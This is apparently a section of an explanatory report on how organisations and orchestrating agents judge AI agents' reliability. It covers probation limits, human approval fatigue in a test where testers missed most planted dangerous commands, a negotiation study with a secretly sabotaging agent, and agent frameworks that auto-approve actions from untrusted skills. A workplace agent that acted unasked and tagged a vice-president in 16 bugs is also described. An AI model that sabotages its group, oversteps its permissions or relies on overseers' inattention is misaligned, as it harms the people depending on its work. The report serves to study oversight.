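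Low stakes can hide dishonesty by the provider too. An agent that charges $1 an invoice earns its provider $7,200 a year from the manufacturer. If the agent can pay out only $100 a day, a dishonest provider has more to gain by behaving well, but with a limit of $10,000 it could steal more in a day than it would earn in a year. Good behaviour under the low limit is therefore poor evidence of how the provider would behave under the high one, however long the probation lasts. The manufacturer could instead keep the limit low enough that the provider still gains more from behaving well than from stealing.

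Reviewers tire and can become less careful over time. Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend planting errors from time to time to find out which. If the manufacturer plants ten wrong matches, a clerk who notices only half of all errors would catch all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. The share of planted errors the clerk catches also gives the manufacturer a rough idea of how many of the agent's own errors go uncorrected.

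### How slow starts favour established agents

Probation can discourage an organisation from switching to a better agent. Suppose the manufacturer already uses an agent that is right 96% of the time and checks a tenth of its work, and a new agent is right 98% of the time. Fully reviewing the new agent's work for two months would take 60 hours, 54 more than the established agent needs. The new agent would make 12 fewer mistakes a month. If each mistake takes 20 minutes to correct, that saves four hours a month, so the manufacturer would need more than a year to make up the extra 54 hours and might reasonably keep the worse agent.

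Rules like TRAP's can prolong this kind of advantage because an agent's level depends on its history as well as its present condition. In one of Shihab and colleagues' examples, two agents with identical trust, stability and risk ended up three levels apart because they had started three levels apart. TRAP can leave such a gap in place as long as conditions stay the same. Shihab and colleagues suggest that an agent's level could gradually decay under stable conditions, but they haven't tested this. An organisation could get a similar effect by periodically requalifying established agents on the same invoices as newcomers.

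The manufacturer could also reduce the checking needed during probation by running the new agent alongside the established one and checking only the invoices on which they disagree. At these success rates, the agents would disagree on at most about 36 invoices a month, which would take less than two hours to check. The comparison would miss any mistake that both agents make, and such mistakes are more likely if the agents share an underlying model. The new agent would still need an approval stage before it could enter matches itself, but the manufacturer would know much sooner whether that stage was worth the clerks' time.

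## Do people and orchestrating agents use trust evidence well?

A trial can give the manufacturer a sound estimate of how often an agent succeeds, but the estimate helps only if whoever assigns the work acts on it. That could be a clerk who approves matches or an orchestrating agent, which splits a job into parts and gives them to other agents.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means trusting an agent further than its reliability justifies, and under-reliance means not trusting it as far as its reliability justifies. When a person approves an agent's work, two shares measure them:

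over-reliance = wrong results approved / all wrong results

under-reliance = correct results rejected / all correct results

An approval rate alone gives neither. Suppose four clerks each review 600 matches from the invoice agent, 588 correct and 12 wrong.

| Clerk | Approval rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the wrong matches | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects 2% of matches at random | 98% | 98% | 2% |
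| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects the wrong matches and half of the correct ones | 49% | 0% | 50% |

The first two clerks have the same approval rate, although one catches every mistake and the other almost none. To tell them apart, the manufacturer has to know which matches were wrong, either from a later audit or because it planted them.

These shares also leave out the time spent checking and correcting. If each mistake takes 20 minutes to correct, correcting 12 takes 4 hours, so it isn't worth spending 30 hours to find them. In that case, a manufacturer that checks everything relies on the agent too little, even if its clerk never makes a wrong decision.

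### What experienced users approve

Some of the best public data on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked users by default before running a command or changing a file, but they could switch to automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

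Anthropic's suggested explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That would be good calibration if experienced users stepped in at the right moments, but the figures don't include how many mistakes they missed. Anthropic notes that automatic approval may also have risen because some users changed a default that didn't suit them. People who found the agent unreliable also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the remaining users would be more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

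The rise in interruptions is ambiguous too. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions, those users would interrupt nearly 10% of turns without being any more watchful than before. Interruptions also don't always mean that the user caught a mistake. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

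Some evidence does suggest that people match their trust to the agent's reliability. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In a separate analysis covering seven months, Anthropic found that people with more expertise in a subject got more work from each instruction and succeeded more often. But these are averages, and they don't show that people trusted the agent less on the tasks it would have failed.

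Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Oversight was therefore lighter on tasks where mistakes seem more likely. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Planted dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured over-reliance directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

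That decline looks like habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But testers who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start, which could explain part of the decline. The testers also had none of their own files at risk.

Anthropic also tested an automatic classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and published the experiment to support making the classifier the default. It does not compare how many safe commands the classifier and the testers blocked, so the experiment provides no evidence about under-reliance.

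In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. People reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This may mean that they review larger, less frequent decisions more carefully, or that more of the plans deserve rejection.

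The earlier comparison of approval stages assumed that a clerk catches 90% of wrong matches, so that about one of the month's 12 gets through. If the clerk caught only 13.6%, about ten would get through. That rate is probably too low for the clerk, because checking invoices is the clerk's job, while an approval request interrupts a programmer's work. Still, the manufacturer would need to plant some errors and count how many the clerk catches before relying on the 90% figure. It could also let fixed rules handle the 570 invoices with an order number, which would leave the clerk only 30 decisions a month.

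### Teams that ignored or limited an agent

A few bad results at the start can have the opposite effect. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that joined team chats at a large technology company, where it filed bug reports, summarised discussions and often acted without being asked. They interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026. One interviewee had begun ignoring the agent early on, after learning "not to trust it". Another felt obliged to watch everything it did.

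Nobody measured the agent's reliability, so ignoring the agent may have been under-reliance or good judgement. The decision is hard to correct because someone who stops using an agent sees no more of its successes. If people dropped any agent that failed at least one of its first three tasks, they would drop an agent with a 90% success rate 27% of the time and one with a 98% success rate 6% of the time, and they would never find out which of those decisions were mistakes.

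Some teams set their own limits on the agent. One treated it like a new employee and gave it only low-stakes tasks in the team's chat, where members could correct its mistakes. Another used it only in contained, low-stakes situations. These limits were meant to build trust in small steps, but Qadri and colleagues found that the agent's uneven abilities often got in the way. It could be excellent at debugging and still misjudge basic social norms, a combination that one participant said rarely occurs in people. It once tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. Participants also struggled to see what had changed inside the agent. One had told it to respond less but didn't know where in its memory the instruction was recorded. The interviews don't show whether any team's limits came to match the agent's reliability.

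People can also over-rely on an agent without deciding to. One participant said that colleagues had stopped answering requests for help in the group chat once the agent reacted, because they assumed someone was dealing with the problem, but in that case the agent didn't help at all.

### Agents that identified a saboteur and still failed to agree

A language model that receives a trust score has to work out what to do with it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with repeated negotiations between five agents. In each game, the agents had up to 15 rounds to agree on a project with five issues and four options for each. A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's. One agent's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail. Every game had at least seven deals that would satisfy all four honest agents.

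The same five agents played 20 games in a row, and each honest agent kept a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent. These scores started at 0.5 and were the only information that carried over between games. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating them:

- In the beta reputation system, the language model counted each agent's good and bad behaviour, and a program turned the counts into a score, with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
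- With a rubric, the model scored each agent on five set measures, such as how often its vote had sunk a deal. The new trust score was 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the score for the latest game.
- In the free-form method, the model chose its own criteria and then used the same 0.7 and 0.3 weights.

Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, and both identified the saboteur quickly. After five games with two hard bargainers among the honest agents, 82.5% to 100% of assessments gave the saboteur the lowest trust score, whereas guessing would do so 25% of the time. The best method differed between the two models, but the beta system came second with both and was the only method that stayed above 89% throughout.

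Yet the scores alone didn't significantly increase agreement under any method. Agreement rose only when Sarker and colleagues also told the agents how to interpret the scores and use them in proposals and votes. The table gives Grok's results in games with one hard bargainer, where its agents agreed 45.5% of the time without trust scores.

| Trust method | Agreement with scores only | Agreement with the same scores and instructions |
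|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation system | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The instructions added 16.5 to 30.5 points without giving the agents any better information about whom to trust. Agents given the instructions but random scores agreed in 55.5% of games, so some of the gain may have come from the instructions themselves, although 55.5% wasn't significantly different from 45.5%. In games with two hard bargainers, the instructions added at most 8 points with the same scores, which could be chance. The instructions made no significant difference to Gemini's results in either setting, even though Gemini had the more accurate trust scores.

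The voting rule explains many of the failures. A deal could pass with one rejection, but the saboteur usually cast that vote, so the deal failed if any honest agent also voted no. Hard bargainers often rejected an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. With two hard bargainers and trust scores, this happened in about 90% of the failed games with Gemini agents and up to 48% of those with Grok agents. The agent that held out had usually identified the saboteur, but it rarely recognised in its written reasoning that its own vote was decisive (0.8% of cases).

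Gemini's agents also distrusted honest agents. Under the rubric, most of the proposals they judged with low trust came from hard bargainers who were honest. An orchestrating agent might similarly mark down an invoice agent for correctly refusing doubtful invoices.

The experiment had only one saboteur, and stronger models may use trust scores better. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini agreed in more than 94% of games without trust scores, which left little room to improve. But the results are a good reason to give an orchestrating agent a rule along with each score. For example, the manufacturer's rule could be to send an invoice without an order number to the outside agent only if the lower bound of that agent's success rate on such invoices was at least 95%, and otherwise to a clerk. Ordinary software could enforce this rule, so it wouldn't depend on the model's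 reasoning.

### Claimed credentials and the origin of a skill

An orchestrating agent that chooses among unfamiliar agents may have only their claims about themselves as evidence. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, lets researchers study this situation and test how easily agents are manipulated. In the simulation, agents representing customers and businesses search, ask questions, negotiate and make transactions.

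The manufacturer could use a similar market to test its own orchestrating agent, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model. It could offer the agent two invoice agents with identical records, one of which also claims an unverified certificate. The order of the two offers should be random, in case the model favours whichever comes first. If the orchestrating agent chose the one with the certificate in 60 or more of 100 trials, the unverified claim would probably be influencing its choices.

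A skill's origin is firmer evidence than a claim, because an agent framework, the software that loads skills and carries out an agent's actions, can record where each instruction came from. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 11 frameworks use this information. Once a skill was loaded, none of them could determine whether the details of an action came from the skill or from the user. Three used a skill's origin when granting permission, in each case to approve more actions automatically.

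In Qwen Code, a skill's file can list tools for the framework to approve automatically, so the skill's author helps decide what the skill may do. OpenClaw has a setting that lets any program packaged with an installed skill run without asking the user. Pochi automatically approves loading a skill because it treats this as a read-only action. This is the least serious of the three, since loading a skill doesn't carry out its instructions, but it does add a stranger's instructions to the model's context.

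A framework could instead treat a skill's origin as a reason for caution. If the manufacturer installed an invoice skill from an unknown author, the framework could ask a person before the skill's first payment or network connection, whatever the skill's file requested. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a record of a skill's origin available at each action so that the framework can apply such checks.

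### What a trust display should contain

None of these studies compared ways of displaying trust evidence, so the design below is an inference from their results. The table shows what the manufacturer might see before the invoice agent starts work.

| Item | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Task | Matching supplier invoices, with a separate entry for those without an order number |
| Version | Model, instructions and tools, and the date of the last change to each |
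| Number of trials | 1,000 at one other firm, none here |
| Source of the outcomes | Counted by the other firm, with no independent check |
| Uncertainty | 97% to 99% for that firm's invoices, 2.5% to 97.5% for the manufacturer's |

Separate entries for each task would have helped the teams whose agent was good at debugging but bad at social norms. Listing the version would let users see whether an instruction or update had taken effect. The source matters because a provider's claim, a customer's count and an independent check deserve different amounts of trust, and a single score doesn't show which of them it came from.

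Showing the number of trials and the uncertainty could stop people from dropping an agent too soon. If an agent failed two of its first three local tasks, the beta estimate would be 40%, but the display would show a range of 7% to 81%. A manager who saw this might well allow a few more harmless tasks before deciding.

The display should also state what the agent may do given the evidence, such as "may propose matches, but a clerk must approve them". The negotiation results suggest that this line could matter more to an orchestrating agent than a more accurate score. People should probably see the display only when making occasional decisions about what an agent may do, because a clerk who sees it 600 times a month may soon stop reading it.

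The manufacturer could test the display by showing it to a random half of its clerks and planting errors for both groups. If clerks without the display caught 50% of the errors and clerks with it caught 70%, about 93 planted errors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Somewhat more errors would be needed if each clerk reviewed many of them. The test should also count rejected correct matches, because clerks would catch every planted error if the display led them to reject every match.
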